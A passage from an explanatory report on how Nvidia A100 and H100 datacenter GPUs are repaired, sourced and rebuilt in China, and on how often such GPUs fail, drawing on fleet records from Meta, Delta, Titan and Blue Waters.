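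The stack is also fragile. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes samples built to resemble HBM, with silicon thinned to 50 micrometers, less than the thickness of a sheet of paper, and bumps 20 micrometers wide. The layers were bonded with heat and pressure. Replacing one bad layer inside a finished stack is even less realistic than replacing the stack. A single unrecoverable defect in one layer ruins the whole stack, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*.

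Factories lose some packages even when they assemble new parts in clean rooms. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) models a GPU with HBM as its baseline. Its figures imply that about 89% of these packages survive final assembly, compared with 79% of packages with twice as many parts. These are not H100 yields, but they suggest how hard the same work would be on a used package full of old resin.

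A workshop can diagnose more than it can repair. The 2021 study used a 3D X-ray microscope to find voids and misaligned bumps without opening the stack, although a workshop's X-ray machine may show only the larger solder balls. In *Module stress reduction for 2.5D TSV based heterogeneous package*, engineers cycled test packages with dummy processors and HBM stacks between −65°C and 125°C, much harsher conditions than those in a data center. Sound-wave scans showed signs of cracking, but the engineers had to cut the packages apart to confirm that the underfill had cracked. A workshop cannot do that to a customer's GPU.

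Ensei calls its method ball grid array (BGA) rework. A BGA is the pattern of solder balls under a package, but an HBM stack in an H100 has microbumps instead. Ensei may be replacing the entire package, processor and memory together, and loosely calling this HBM replacement, or it may have access to a packaging factory. Its page has no test results that would show which is true.

Replacing the entire package is the more practical fix for dead memory, since it involves only the outer solder balls. Shenzhen companies already move processors between gaming cards in large numbers. But the repairer needs a working package of the right type, which would normally have to come from a donor card.

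Repair is likely to get harder if future packages use hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts directly without solder. Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration* promotes a way to remove a defective chip from such an assembly, but only within about a week of bonding at room temperature. Adeia says manufacturers have typically thrown the whole assembly away until now.

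### Faults in the processor

No workshop can repair a cracked or burned-out processor, and Shilov says a separated interposer is also beyond repair. The only remedy for either is a replacement package. Shilov considers both kinds of damage relatively rare, but he gives no repair data.

A processor can also develop bad cells in its cache, the small, fast memory on the chip itself. Under Nvidia's policy, a GPU can qualify for replacement after more than two distinct uncorrectable errors in one part of the cache, or more than four, depending on the error checking used there. Some Blackwell GPUs have spare sections of cache, but a technician cannot replace the bad cells in an A100 or H100.

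Other processor errors are software problems. Delta's A100s logged 3,857 errors in the GPU System Processor, a small helper processor that handles some of the driver's work. These errors almost always stopped the GPU, and staff had to reset it or reboot the server. A GPU with this fault can look dead but need no soldering. Cui and colleagues name firmware bugs and heavy workloads as causes, and report that Amazon's cloud division recommends turning the helper processor off for stability.

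### From error message to load test

No published account describes an H100's full path through a Chinese workshop, but the manuals and repair advertisements give enough detail to reconstruct a plausible case. Suppose an eight-GPU server loses contact with one H100 module during a training run because the module's voltage regulator has failed. The log shows XID 79, and the job stops on all eight GPUs.

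The operator turns the server off and on, updates its firmware and reseats the module, but the server still doesn't detect it. The module also fails in another slot, while a healthy module works in the original one, so the operator sends the bad module to a workshop.

The technician first looks for bent pins and burn marks, then measures the board's power lines and finds a short circuit in one of them. A thermal camera shows one transistor heating up when a small current flows through that line, and the technician replaces the transistor. If the power lines had been normal, the technician might have X-rayed the solder balls next.

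The module now starts, but it may have other faults. Row remapping is permanent, so the technician can read how many bad memory rows the GPU has already replaced and whether the failure flag is set. A module with the flag set is a poor buy even if the power repair was perfect.

The next step is a load test in a server with proper cooling. Nvidia's standard diagnostic software has a long test that stresses the whole system for about 30 minutes. This can reveal overheating and many memory errors, but it may miss a cracked joint. A good workshop would therefore run the module for longer, through several cycles of heating and cooling, and make it exchange data with other GPUs.

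### What does Ensei promise, and how often do repairs work?

Ensei is registered in Hong Kong and does its repairs in Japan. It advertises to data centers generally and does not mention smuggled hardware on its page. Its terms are useful because no Chinese workshop has published a comparable list.

| Service | Ensei's terms |
|---|---|
| Repair | $2,000 to $8,000; connectors cost least and HBM work most |
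| Diagnosis without repair | $350, with X-ray images |
| Total time | One to two weeks |
| Warranty | 90 days; free repair if the same fault returns |
| Discount for 10 to 49 GPUs | 15% |
| Discount for 50 to 99 GPUs | 20% |

Diagnosis takes one to three business days, and the repair takes another three to seven once the customer accepts the quote. Before returning the GPU, Ensei runs it under load for a long period, which is called a burn-in test. It can also send an engineer to the customer's data center.

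Ensei's top price is nearly three times the $2,800 maximum that the larger Shenzhen firm quoted in 2025. Cheaper labor and parts in Shenzhen may explain some of the difference. The Shenzhen firm may also avoid the hardest jobs, since $2,800 would leave little money for a replacement package.

The 90-day warranty should cover a repair that fails quickly, such as a reflow that closed a crack only temporarily, but it won't cover a joint that breaks again after six months. If Ensei cannot fix a GPU, the customer pays only for the diagnosis, so the company has good reason to turn down doubtful cases.

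We found no published success rate for A100 or H100 repairs from Ensei, the Shenzhen firms or anyone else. Any such rate would depend heavily on which GPUs a workshop accepted. At Delta, for example, staff replaced four A100s that would not start. A repairable fault on the board can cause this, although the study does not give the cause. Staff also replaced two H100s that had uncorrectable memory errors and failed row remappings, and those two would probably have needed new packages.

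## Where do parts and refurbished cards come from?

Nobody has documented where Chinese workshops get the parts they use to fix A100s and H100s. BNN Bloomberg says the repairers' services include replacing broken parts, but not who supplies the replacements. Most likely, ordinary components come from Shenzhen's electronics markets, and Nvidia-specific parts come from dead or surplus cards that workshops strip.

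The best evidence comes from GamersNexus, a US hardware review outlet that spent three weeks in Asia in 2025 filming GPU dealers, repairers and users. Its documentary covers gaming cards more than datacenter GPUs, so the table separates what is available in China from what A100 and H100 repairers are known to use.

| Source | Is it available in China? | Do A100 and H100 repairers use it? |
|---|---|---|
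| Ordinary board components | Yes | Almost certainly, though no report confirms it |
| Donor cards | Yes; shops salvage chips from dead boards | Probably |
| Factory rejects and spares | Probably, according to GamersNexus | One apparent case |
| Retired foreign servers | Used A100s are on sale, but their origin is unclear | Unknown |
| Newly smuggled GPUs | Yes | Suppliers offer them as whole replacements; there is no sign that anyone strips them |

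### Components from Shenzhen's markets

Steve Burke, who runs GamersNexus, told the podcast ChinaTalk that when a video card dies, the processor is usually fine and the failed part is more often a power transistor or capacitor that costs three cents. His experience is mainly with gaming cards, and memory seems to be a bigger problem on H100s, judging by the Delta supercomputer's error logs. But when the fault is in the power circuitry, a Shenzhen workshop should be able to get a replacement part easily.

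GamersNexus met Vincent, a trader in the city whose cousin sells chips to people who repair broken cards or build new ones. Burke said he could take a product idea to the SEG Market in Huaqiangbei, find someone to make the circuit board and someone else to sell him the capacitors and transistors, and probably have a sample within a couple of days.

Supply is good because the hardware is mostly made nearby. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, but according to Burke, Chinese companies make the circuit boards and coolers and supply nearly all the other components. He said Chinese factories also do much of the assembly for the Hopper generation.

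A cheap part can be enough to repair an expensive GPU. 3DTested describes how a technician known as northwestrepair revived a $30,000 H200 by fixing its power connector. Most of the pins were bent, probably because someone had forced the cable in. The connector is easy to buy because gaming cards use the same type.

Other connectors are harder to replace. In Tom's Hardware's *‘Never in your life buy a 5090 Founders Edition’*, a technician declares one of Nvidia's own gaming cards unrepairable because he cannot find a replacement for a damaged internal connector. An SXM module has connectors that ordinary graphics cards don't use, so a workshop may have to take them from a donor card.

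### What GamersNexus found in the repair shops

GamersNexus found independent shops that take processors and memory from the dead boards of restricted GPUs and reuse them, often in cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One shop owner in Zhengzhou, who is also a popular video maker, regularly gets large orders for high-memory cards to run language models. GamersNexus also met a man who considered removing and reballing a processor the easy part of the job.

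The RTX 4090 gaming card normally has 24 gigabytes of memory. Chinese companies were already doubling that before the RTX 5090 came out, according to *Gamers Nexus Investigation Reveals Sprawling AI GPU Black Market Operation In China* (Law, 2025). A Hong Kong dealer's price list included the 48-gigabyte version alongside A100s. Buyers want the extra memory because it determines which models they can use. A researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong told Gamers Nexus that he could wait an extra day or two for a slow GPU to finish, but a model that doesn't fit in memory won't run.

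Burke told ChinaTalk that he realized how significant these shops were only while editing the film. They keep restricted chips in circulation after a fixable part fails, so China's supply shrinks more slowly. He knew of no U.S. shop that could do the memory modifications.

Two accounts suggest that someone also rebuilds datacenter GPUs. Vinci Chow, who built the AI servers for the Chinese University of Hong Kong's economics department, told GamersNexus that one of its A100s was a modified SXM module. The department had bought its A100s legally around 2022 for less than $10,000 each. Burke said separately that a factory reject among "the university's accelerators" appeared to contain parts from other defective units or spares. He may have been describing the same GPU.

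Neither account explains how the technician did it. Moving the package to a new circuit board would require the same skills as a difficult H100 repair, but mounting the whole module on an adapter would be much easier. The accounts are therefore only weak evidence that workshops can transplant an A100's package.

### Factory rejects, used cards and new arrivals

Factory rejects would make good donor cards, since a GPU with a perfect package can fail inspection because of its board. According to GamersNexus, middlemen buy rejects with minor or fixable defects from factories, and repairers sometimes fix them for resale. GamersNexus also says that repair shops build high-end cards with parts from Nvidia's defective products. Burke was more cautious in the ChinaTalk interview, saying that a defective accelerator goes into a bin at the factory and that it is unclear what happens to it next. There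 are no figures for how many rejects reach repairers.

Some processors arrive from abroad already removed from their cards. GamersNexus describes a Chinese citizen in the United States, nicknamed "the Plug", who buys graphics cards from private owners across several western states. He tests them on a rig in his Prius, strips them and ships the processors to companies in China. A bare processor is much easier to carry than a large gaming card. The same method would work for an A100 package, but GamersNexus describes it only for graphics cards.

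Retired foreign servers are another plausible source, since the A100 is now six years old and data centers outside China have reason to replace it with something faster. However, no public account describes a retired foreign server reaching a Chinese repairer. The dead GPUs that foreign operators discard are a more likely source of parts, because A100 prices have risen sharply in 2026 and a smuggler would earn more by selling a working server whole than by stripping it for parts.

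New smuggled hardware is still reaching China. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported on a discovery of such hardware in late November. But at black-market prices, new servers are too valuable to strip for parts, and a Blackwell package wouldn't fit an H100's circuit board.

A new H100 is more useful to the owner of a broken one as a complete replacement than as a source of parts. Chow said suppliers of PCIe cards were fairly confident they could honor a warranty, because they could give the customer another card and try to move the faulty one out, apparently to another country. This resembles Nvidia's warranty replacement, but each exchange requires another smuggled GPU.

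### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

The largest documented rebuilding business in China takes the chips off working RTX 5090 gaming cards and puts them on smaller boards for servers. US rules also bar these cards from China.

The rebuild mainly changes the card's size and cooling. A normal RTX 5090 is three or four slots wide and releases much of its heat inside the computer (Spider's Web, *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka*, 2026). The rebuilt card is two slots wide and has a blower, a fan that pushes hot air straight out of the back. Cards with blowers are noisier and usually run hotter, so they suit gaming PCs poorly, but a server can hold several of them side by side.

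Chinese factories have taken apart Nvidia RTX 4090 cards to reuse their parts. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes a visit to one factory by a user of a Chinese internet forum. Workers there were moving the cards' processors and memory to new boards fitted with blower fans.

By 2025 the process was highly automated. In a video described by 3DTested, machines lift off the processor and memory chips, and workers clean and reball them. Other machines place the small components on the new board to within 15 micrometers. The board then goes through an oven filled with nitrogen, which keeps the hot solder from oxidizing. The factory throws away bad processors.

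A video that appeared in October 2026, shared by the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC, shows hundreds of RTX 5090s in one Chinese workshop, according to *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip* (Nguyễn, 2026). Many looked almost new. They included Asus, Gigabyte and PNY cards and Nvidia's own Founders Edition, so the workshop seems to have been buying whatever it could get.

The total number of conversions is uncertain. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarizes a Tom's Hardware report that estimated it at thousands of cards a day, but notes that the estimate rests on the leaked video. Even 1,000 a day would be 365,000 a year. The video shows a few hundred cards in one room, which is not enough to establish a daily rate for that site or for the whole country.

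Rebuilt cards can also be hard to repair. In Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation*, northwestrepair tries to fix a 4090 with a 48-gigabyte board. He replaces memory and patches several connections, but has to give up because traces buried inside the board have failed.

These factories give China a large pool of people and machines that can remove a big processor without destroying it. A technician from an RTX 5090 line could learn to move the whole package of an A100 or H100, but working on a gaming card's separate memory chips would not prepare them well to replace an HBM stack, which is sealed inside the package beside the processor.

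### Why are HBM and processors the scarce parts?

Repair workshops can't buy the processor or the HBM for an H100 on the open market. TSMC makes the processor for Nvidia, and an RTX 5090 processor can't replace it. The United States put HBM itself under export control in December 2024, so a Chinese workshop can't lawfully order it from the big foreign manufacturers.

Some HBM has reached China regardless, but chipmakers are eager to get it. Epoch AI identifies HBM as the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. Huawei stockpiled foreign HBM before the controls and has since obtained smuggled HBM. Epoch AI estimates that these two sources will provide memory for about 510,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had very little HBM to offer at the start of the year.

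Much of Huawei's stockpile was HBM2E, the same generation of memory as in the 80-gigabyte A100. So roughly the right memory has been in China, but held by a company that can package it with new processors. A repair workshop would have to outbid Huawei's suppliers for a memory stack and probably couldn't install it, so it needs a complete package from another A100 or H100.

A dead card's value as a donor depends on which part failed. If an H100's processor or HBM has failed, the owner would need a scarce replacement package to revive it, so the card is usually worth more for its connectors, power components and cooler than it would be repaired. An H100 with a good package on a ruined board is a much more valuable donor, because its package could revive a card with dead memory if the workshop can move it safely.

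### How far can donor cards stretch?

Suppose four H100s fail. One has dead memory, and the other three need board parts. A workshop strips the first and uses its parts to repair the others, so four failed GPUs yield three working ones. If each stripped card could supply parts for only one repair, two failed GPUs would yield one working GPU.

The table follows 1,000 GPUs for five years under these assumptions and three more: 10% of the working GPUs fail each year, every repair succeeds, and no new GPUs arrive. The 10% is a round number for illustration, not an estimate.

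| Assumption | Net loss each year | Still working after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 10% | 590 |
| One donor restores one other GPU | 5% | 774 |
| One donor restores three other GPUs | 2.5% | 881 |

Stripping donor cards for parts therefore slows the loss of cards considerably but does not end it. Workshops could lose even fewer when a repair needs only a transistor they can buy on the market, because they then don't have to strip another card.

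However, every working GPU needs a working package, and swapping parts does not create more of them. If 40 out of 100 failed H100s have dead packages, at most 60 can return to service, even with unlimited boards and connectors. Repairing three out of four is possible only if no more than a quarter have dead packages. Burke's experience with gaming cards makes that seem realistic, but Delta's memory problems suggest it could be optimistic for H100s. Packages from outside the pool, such as those on factory rejects, would raise the limit.

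Operators can also pool working GPUs without soldering. If eight servers each have seven working modules and one dead one, the seven good modules from one server can replace the dead ones in the others, which gives seven complete servers. The owner still has 56 working GPUs, but can again run jobs that need eight closely linked GPUs. The eight dead modules can go to a workshop to be repaired or stripped for parts.

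### Buying a used A100 or a refurbished server

Refurbishment means testing, cleaning, repairing or rebuilding a used GPU for resale. Buyers in China can choose single cards or whole servers, but GamersNexus found that single PCIe cards were easier to get. Chow said nearly all his suppliers recommended them over eight-GPU systems, which are hard to smuggle.

Prices varied widely in 2025. The Hong Kong dealer listed an 80-gigabyte A100 at 75,000 yuan (about $10,500), while Chow thought an aging A100 would cost almost $20,000. The difference could reflect the card's condition or the dealer's markup.

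Like a repairer, a buyer can read the count of replaced memory rows and run a long load test on the GPU. But Nvidia's standard tools don't show how many hours the GPU has run, how hot it was during that time, or whether someone has reballed the package. A rebuilt card may be especially hard to judge because its board and package may have come from GPUs with different histories.

The best-documented fakes are gaming cards. Scammers in China sold an RTX 4090 for $222 with a piece of plastic in place of the processor (Nasir, 2026, *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*). The chip markings gave a production date of 2030. Another buyer paid $4,193 to a third-party seller on Amazon for a used RTX 5090 and received one with no processor or circuit board (TweakTown, 2026, *Redditor buys RTX 5090 for around $4,000 from Amazon*). Harvesting a card for its chips leaves an empty shell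 like this, although nobody has traced this one to a conversion factory.

Some offers are doubtful but not proven fake. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* describes a card with three times the normal memory for less than $4,000, about 65% of the price of an unmodified one. Gerke questions both the price and the specifications in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*.

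With an A100 or H100, a real GPU that has a hidden repair or few spare memory rows left is a greater risk than a fake with no processor. The fake would fail as soon as the buyer tried to use it, but the real GPU can pass a short test. A seller who knows about either problem has little reason to mention it.

The buyer's main protection is therefore the seller's warranty. Chow's university requires one for its purchases, and he said a buyer in Hong Kong could sue a supplier who failed to deliver, since buying the GPUs is legal there. For eight-GPU systems, suppliers included a warranty in the contract but could not guarantee they would be able to honor it.

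## How often do datacenter GPUs fail, and how long do they last?

Published records of large GPU fleets suggest permanent losses of a few percent a year, and less than 1% in the best cases. Anonymous industry sources gave Reuters a much worse estimate for the Chinese market, saying that an Nvidia GPU runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, about half of all GPUs would need repair in a given year if the average is two years, or about a fifth if it is five.

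People who repair GPUs are likely to underestimate how long GPUs last, because they never see the ones that keep working. The H100 was also less than three years old in July 2025, so any H100 that had reached a workshop by then had failed early. But no known failure records cover smuggled GPUs, and the fleets with good records are mostly American supercomputers and training clusters, which probably have better cooling and support than smuggled servers.

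### Interruptions and permanent failures

An interruption stops a computing job, while a permanent failure keeps a GPU out of service until someone repairs or replaces it. Most published figures count interruptions, because companies that train AI models care mainly about lost time. Counting every interruption as a permanent failure greatly exaggerates the number of GPUs lost.

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found one failure every 7.9 hours on clusters of 1,024 GPUs. That is about 1,100 failures a year, or more than one per GPU. No operator replaces its entire fleet every year, so most of these failures must have been temporary or unrelated to the GPUs.

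Most CPU and GPU faults at Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, did not require a new part. In the machine's first years, its manufacturer, Cray, replaced every CPU that seemed to fail. Most of the removed CPUs worked when engineers tested them, so from 2017 Cray tried a reboot first. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, reports 1,525 CPU faults in about eight years, of which only 140 involved a CPU that had really failed. The GPU faults were more serious, as nearly a third required a new GPU, while a reboot was enough for the rest.

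The share of failures that a restart can fix varies widely between two studies of AI training cited in *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026). Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining failures were not all permanent, because *Leto* groups hardware resets with repairs and replacements.

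### What Meta's training runs show

The best-known figures come from Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, a language model that the company trained on up to 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, as Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by a Korean AI infrastructure company, recounts. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to HBM. Scaled up to a year, the rates are:

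- GPU faults: 148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 6.1%
- HBM faults: 72 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 3.0%

Together they come to about nine faults per 100 GPUs a year. This is best read as an upper limit on permanent failures during the run, because a restart or reset would have cleared some of the faults, and a single bad GPU can stop a job several times before engineers find it. The limit is imperfect because the count leaves out any GPUs that engineers removed before they could cause an interruption.

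Even so, the Reuters range is too high for this fleet. If 20% to 50% of Meta's H100s had needed repair each year, between 480 and 1,210 of them would have failed in 54 days. The run had only 419 interruptions from all causes, including software and network problems. But these H100s were fairly new, and a 54-day run cannot show how often they would fail after four years.

Meta later described a larger run, on about 32,000 GPUs, in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The run had 678 interruptions. HBM caused 155 of them, more than any other source. Faults in the GPU's computing circuits, previously the top cause, ranked fourth with 50. The run averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server held eight GPUs, the two runs compare as follows.

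| Events per 100 GPUs a year | Llama 3 run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| All interruptions | 17 | 10 |
| GPU faults, excluding HBM | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| HBM faults | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in GPU faults to fixes for specific problems and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation lowers the fault rate among the remaining GPUs, but the ones Meta isolated may have needed repair or replacement. Some GPU faults may also have been counted under PCIe devices instead. Those devices, some of which were GPUs, caused 122 interruptions in the later run but were a minor problem in the earlier one.

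A few bad machines can also inflate the interruption count. In the later run, engineers traced 37 interruptions, all involving corrupted or invalid numbers, to seven servers.

The interruption rate can also vary widely within one company. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. At the per-GPU rate of the 32,000-GPU run, the larger cluster would have failed about every 50 minutes. They do not explain why it had so many more failures per GPU.

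### Blackwell GPUs and ByteDance's servers

Lablup's own data cover 504 B200s over 55 days in 2025. Ten of the cluster's 17 failures produced a GPU error code, which is a rate of about 13 per 100 GPUs per year. That is higher than the combined GPU and HBM rate in either Meta run. But the usual response to each of the ten codes was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, so possibly no B200 failed permanently. The sample is also very small.

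Over 73 days, three of the B200 cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job. Operators repeatedly excluded at least two of the three because they had become slow. A slow GPU may produce no error message, but it can delay hundreds of others that must wait for its results.

The most relevant Chinese evidence is ByteDance's breakdown of failures in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, which Lablup reprints. Memory errors were the largest category, at 38.9% of failures. GPUs that disappeared from their servers made up 2.0%, and NVLink errors 1.7%. The breakdown does not give the number of failures per GPU, so it cannot be used to calculate an annual failure rate. But it matches Meta's later experience that memory causes the most trouble.

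### Does IBM's 2 to 5% a month refer to GPUs?

A failure rate of 2% to 5% a month is usually credited to IBM. Li and colleagues, who cite it secondhand, apply it to nodes, which are whole servers. If it referred to GPUs, 24% to 60% of them would fail each year, which would seem to support the repairers.

An AI server usually contains eight GPUs. If every server failure were the permanent failure of one GPU, a failure rate of 24% of servers a year would mean that 3% of GPUs failed each year, and a rate of 60% would mean 7.5%. The actual GPU failure rate would be lower, since servers also fail because of their power supplies, network cards, storage and ordinary memory.

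If nodes are the right unit, IBM's figure is consistent with Meta's and much lower than the repairers' estimate. But it includes all kinds of hardware failures, some of which may need only a reboot.

### How often does memory fail on A100s and H100s?

A100 memory appears fairly reliable. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, examined logs from 10,693 GPUs in three US supercomputers, Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter. All were A100s except for 400 A40s in Delta. The logs covered 259 to 388 days, depending on the machine. In each machine, fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs had an uncorrectable memory error in that time. Even if all of those GPUs had needed replacement, the loss would have been less than 1% a year.

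The number of affected GPUs is a much better guide to permanent failures than the number of errors, because a few GPUs can produce huge bursts of errors. Polaris logged 39,144 uncorrectable errors on a single day in October 2023, and its overall error rate was more than 2,500 times Delta's.

The uncorrectable memory errors that Cui and colleagues counted on Delta work out to about 3 a year per 100 A100s and 10 a year per 100 H100s. They suspect that the H100's larger memory is the main reason for the higher rate. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was only 24% shorter on the H100.

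Most of these errors did not ruin the GPU. The eight failed row replacements on H100s are more worrying. That is a rate of 3.3 per 100 H100s a year, though some may have occurred on the same GPU.

| Per 100 GPUs a year on Delta | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Failed row replacements | 0 | 3.3 |
| GPU replacements described in the study | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The last row comes from the four A100s and two H100s that staff replaced. If those were the only replacements, Delta's permanent failure rate was less than 1% for both models. But two H100 replacements are too few to establish a rate, and an underlying H100 rate of 3% would not be surprising.

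These results also depend on how researchers count errors. Zhu and colleagues found only two uncorrectable memory errors across all of Delta's A100s and A40s in 388 days. Cui and colleagues found far more in a longer study, but they also counted repeated single-bit errors in the same location, which Nvidia's driver treats as uncorrectable.

Delta's GPUs also ran under mild conditions in some respects. Water cooling kept the H100s at an average of 37°C and never let them exceed 48°C, whereas a GPU that trains models around the clock in an air-cooled server could run at more than 80°C. Average utilization was 41% for the H100s and 51% for the A100s. However, the H100 data cover only the first months that those GPUs were in operation, when defects in new units tend to show up.

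### Seven years of GPU failures on Titan

The longest detailed record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019, longer than any H100 has been in use. It used 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each node.

Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that GPU problems on the Titan supercomputer at first stopped a job about once every seven days, compared with a projected rate of once a day. Failures began to rise in July 2015. At the worst point, after about three and a half years in service, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day. Over a full year, that rate would have affected 23% of the machine, compared with 0.3% at the original rate.

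The cause was a manufacturing defect on the circuit board, and the processor was sound. Some of the board's resistors had no protection against sulfur in the air, so they slowly corroded until the circuit broke. Engineers could not easily repair the boards, so they replaced the GPUs. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, so replacements were scarce, but the laboratory had installed 9,500 by July 2017.

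*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016 and records how each one first failed, if it did.

| What happened first | GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The server lost contact with the GPU | 1,127 | 5.8% |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 3,093 | 16.0% |
| No recorded failure of either kind | 15,099 | 78.2% |

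Oak Ridge replaced many of the GPUs as a precaution before they had worked for seven years, and nobody knows how long they would have lasted. Statisticians call such cases censored. The analysis counts the time that each censored GPU worked, without assuming that it failed when staff removed it. The 78% therefore doesn't mean that 78% of the GPUs survived for seven years.

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation, enough to estimate a rough annual failure rate. Dividing the 4,220 first failures in the older batch by 100,000 GPU-years gives about 4% a year. The newer replacement GPUs had few failures, so including them would change the result little. Not every first failure was permanent, but both kinds were typical signs of the bad resistors and often led to a replacement.

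### Heat, age and bad batches

GPUs in warmer parts of Titan failed sooner. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and the air warmed as it rose. Min and colleagues found that GPUs in the top cage had the shortest lives. Cage position affected lost connections more than memory errors. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) found the same pattern when analyzing the data with a neural network.

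Heat also helped predict which GPUs would fail. Nvidia built a model that used each GPU's age, location and exposure to heat. When failures were at their peak, it predicted more than 90% of them, so Oak Ridge could replace many of the weakest GPUs before they failed.

Zhu and colleagues' study of A100s in three supercomputers seems to contradict this, because it found no strong link between memory errors and temperature, power or utilization. But it covered only memory errors over about a year, whereas Titan's resistors took several years to fail. Good cooling may therefore extend the life of the board even if it does little to prevent random memory errors.

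GPUs of the same model can fail at very different rates on different machines. Blue Waters had 4,228 K20Xs, most from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's, and staff replaced only 123 in about eight years, or roughly 0.4% a year. Bode and colleagues found that GPU faults rose modestly as the machine aged. The fault rate then stayed nearly flat from 2018 to 2021, even though users ran far fewer GPU jobs after 2019, so the researchers concluded that age mattered more than workload.

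The comparison with Titan is inexact because one record counts replacements and the other counts first failures, but this is unlikely to explain a roughly tenfold difference. Differences in cooling and air quality may have mattered, though Bode and colleagues do not investigate why their GPUs did so much better.

### What can a 2012 GPU show about an H100?

The Titan and Blue Waters supercomputers show that datacenter GPUs can work for seven or eight years. Titan also shows that, even after a good early record, a hidden defect can appear in thousands of GPUs at about the same age. The same could happen to H100s, and their owners would have little warning.

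Titan's record can't be used to estimate how quickly HBM wears out, because its K20X GPUs had no HBM. Each K20X has 6 gigabytes of memory in separate chips on the circuit board. It also uses about a third as much power as an H100 module and lacks the H100's large package, which holds the processor and memory stacks on a silicon interposer. Repeated heating and cooling could crack the joints inside that package after five or six years, a risk that can't be assessed from Titan's record.

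A100s are a better guide because they use HBM in a similar package. Delta's A100s had been running for about two and a half years when the study ended, and they showed no sign of mass failure. But the ages that matter for China are higher, since the oldest A100s there are now about six years old.

### Do GPUs last only one to three years?

According to a widely repeated claim, heavily used datacenter GPUs last only one to three years. The claim comes from an unnamed specialist at Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose remarks circulated in 2024. Alphabet has experience with large fleets, but the claim came with no data, so outsiders cannot tell which GPUs it referred to or what counted as the end of a GPU's life.

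This claim is almost certainly wrong as a general statement about when GPUs break. A three-year average life would mean that about a third of a fleet failed each year. Delta's A100s and the GPUs in Blue Waters failed at far lower rates, and Titan's GPUs approached that rate only at the height of its resistor problem. The claim could still be true of some badly cooled servers, or of a model with a serious defect.

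The claim is more plausible if it refers to economic life, the period in which a GPU earns more than it costs to run. Physical life ends when the GPU breaks and nobody can repair it. In most countries economic life ends first, because a newer GPU does much more work with the same electricity and floor space.

Oak Ridge, for example, had good reason to retire thousands of working GPUs when it shut down its Titan supercomputer, because Titan's successor, Summit, was more than eight times as fast on the standard test for supercomputers. According to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), Titan's operations manager, Stephen McNally, said that the machine had "run its course", but also that its seven-year-old components were still producing important scientific results.

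Export controls give owners in China more reason to keep old GPUs, because they cannot easily buy better ones. The tripling of A100 server prices by June 2026 suggests that buyers still value GPUs well past the age of three. More A100s and H100s in China will therefore probably stay in service until they break, whereas elsewhere many would be retired first.

### Do repaired GPUs fail again?

None of these studies follows GPUs after a workshop has repaired them, but they suggest that a GPU with a history of faults is riskier than one without. Nvidia considered the number of past failures when it advised Oak Ridge on which GPUs to replace. The 2026 reanalysis of Titan covered only first failures, partly because one failure can trigger another.

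But those GPUs had failed and been returned to service without a proper repair. A good repair removes the original cause, so it should lower the risk of the same fault, but it doesn't renew the rest of the GPU. A five-year-old H100 with a new power transistor still has five-year-old memory, solder joints and connectors.

A repaired GPU is therefore likely to fail at least as often as others of the same age, and more often if the workshop only softened a cracked joint until it made contact again. Titan's replacement GPUs, which failed much less often than the originals, are not a useful guide because the workshops are returning old GPUs to service rather than replacing them.

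A workshop's short warranty also doesn't show whether a repaired GPU will last. If GPUs fail at 9% a year, only about 2% will fail within 90 days. A repair could triple the risk of failure over the following years and still lead to few warranty claims.

### Three annual failure rates for GPUs in China

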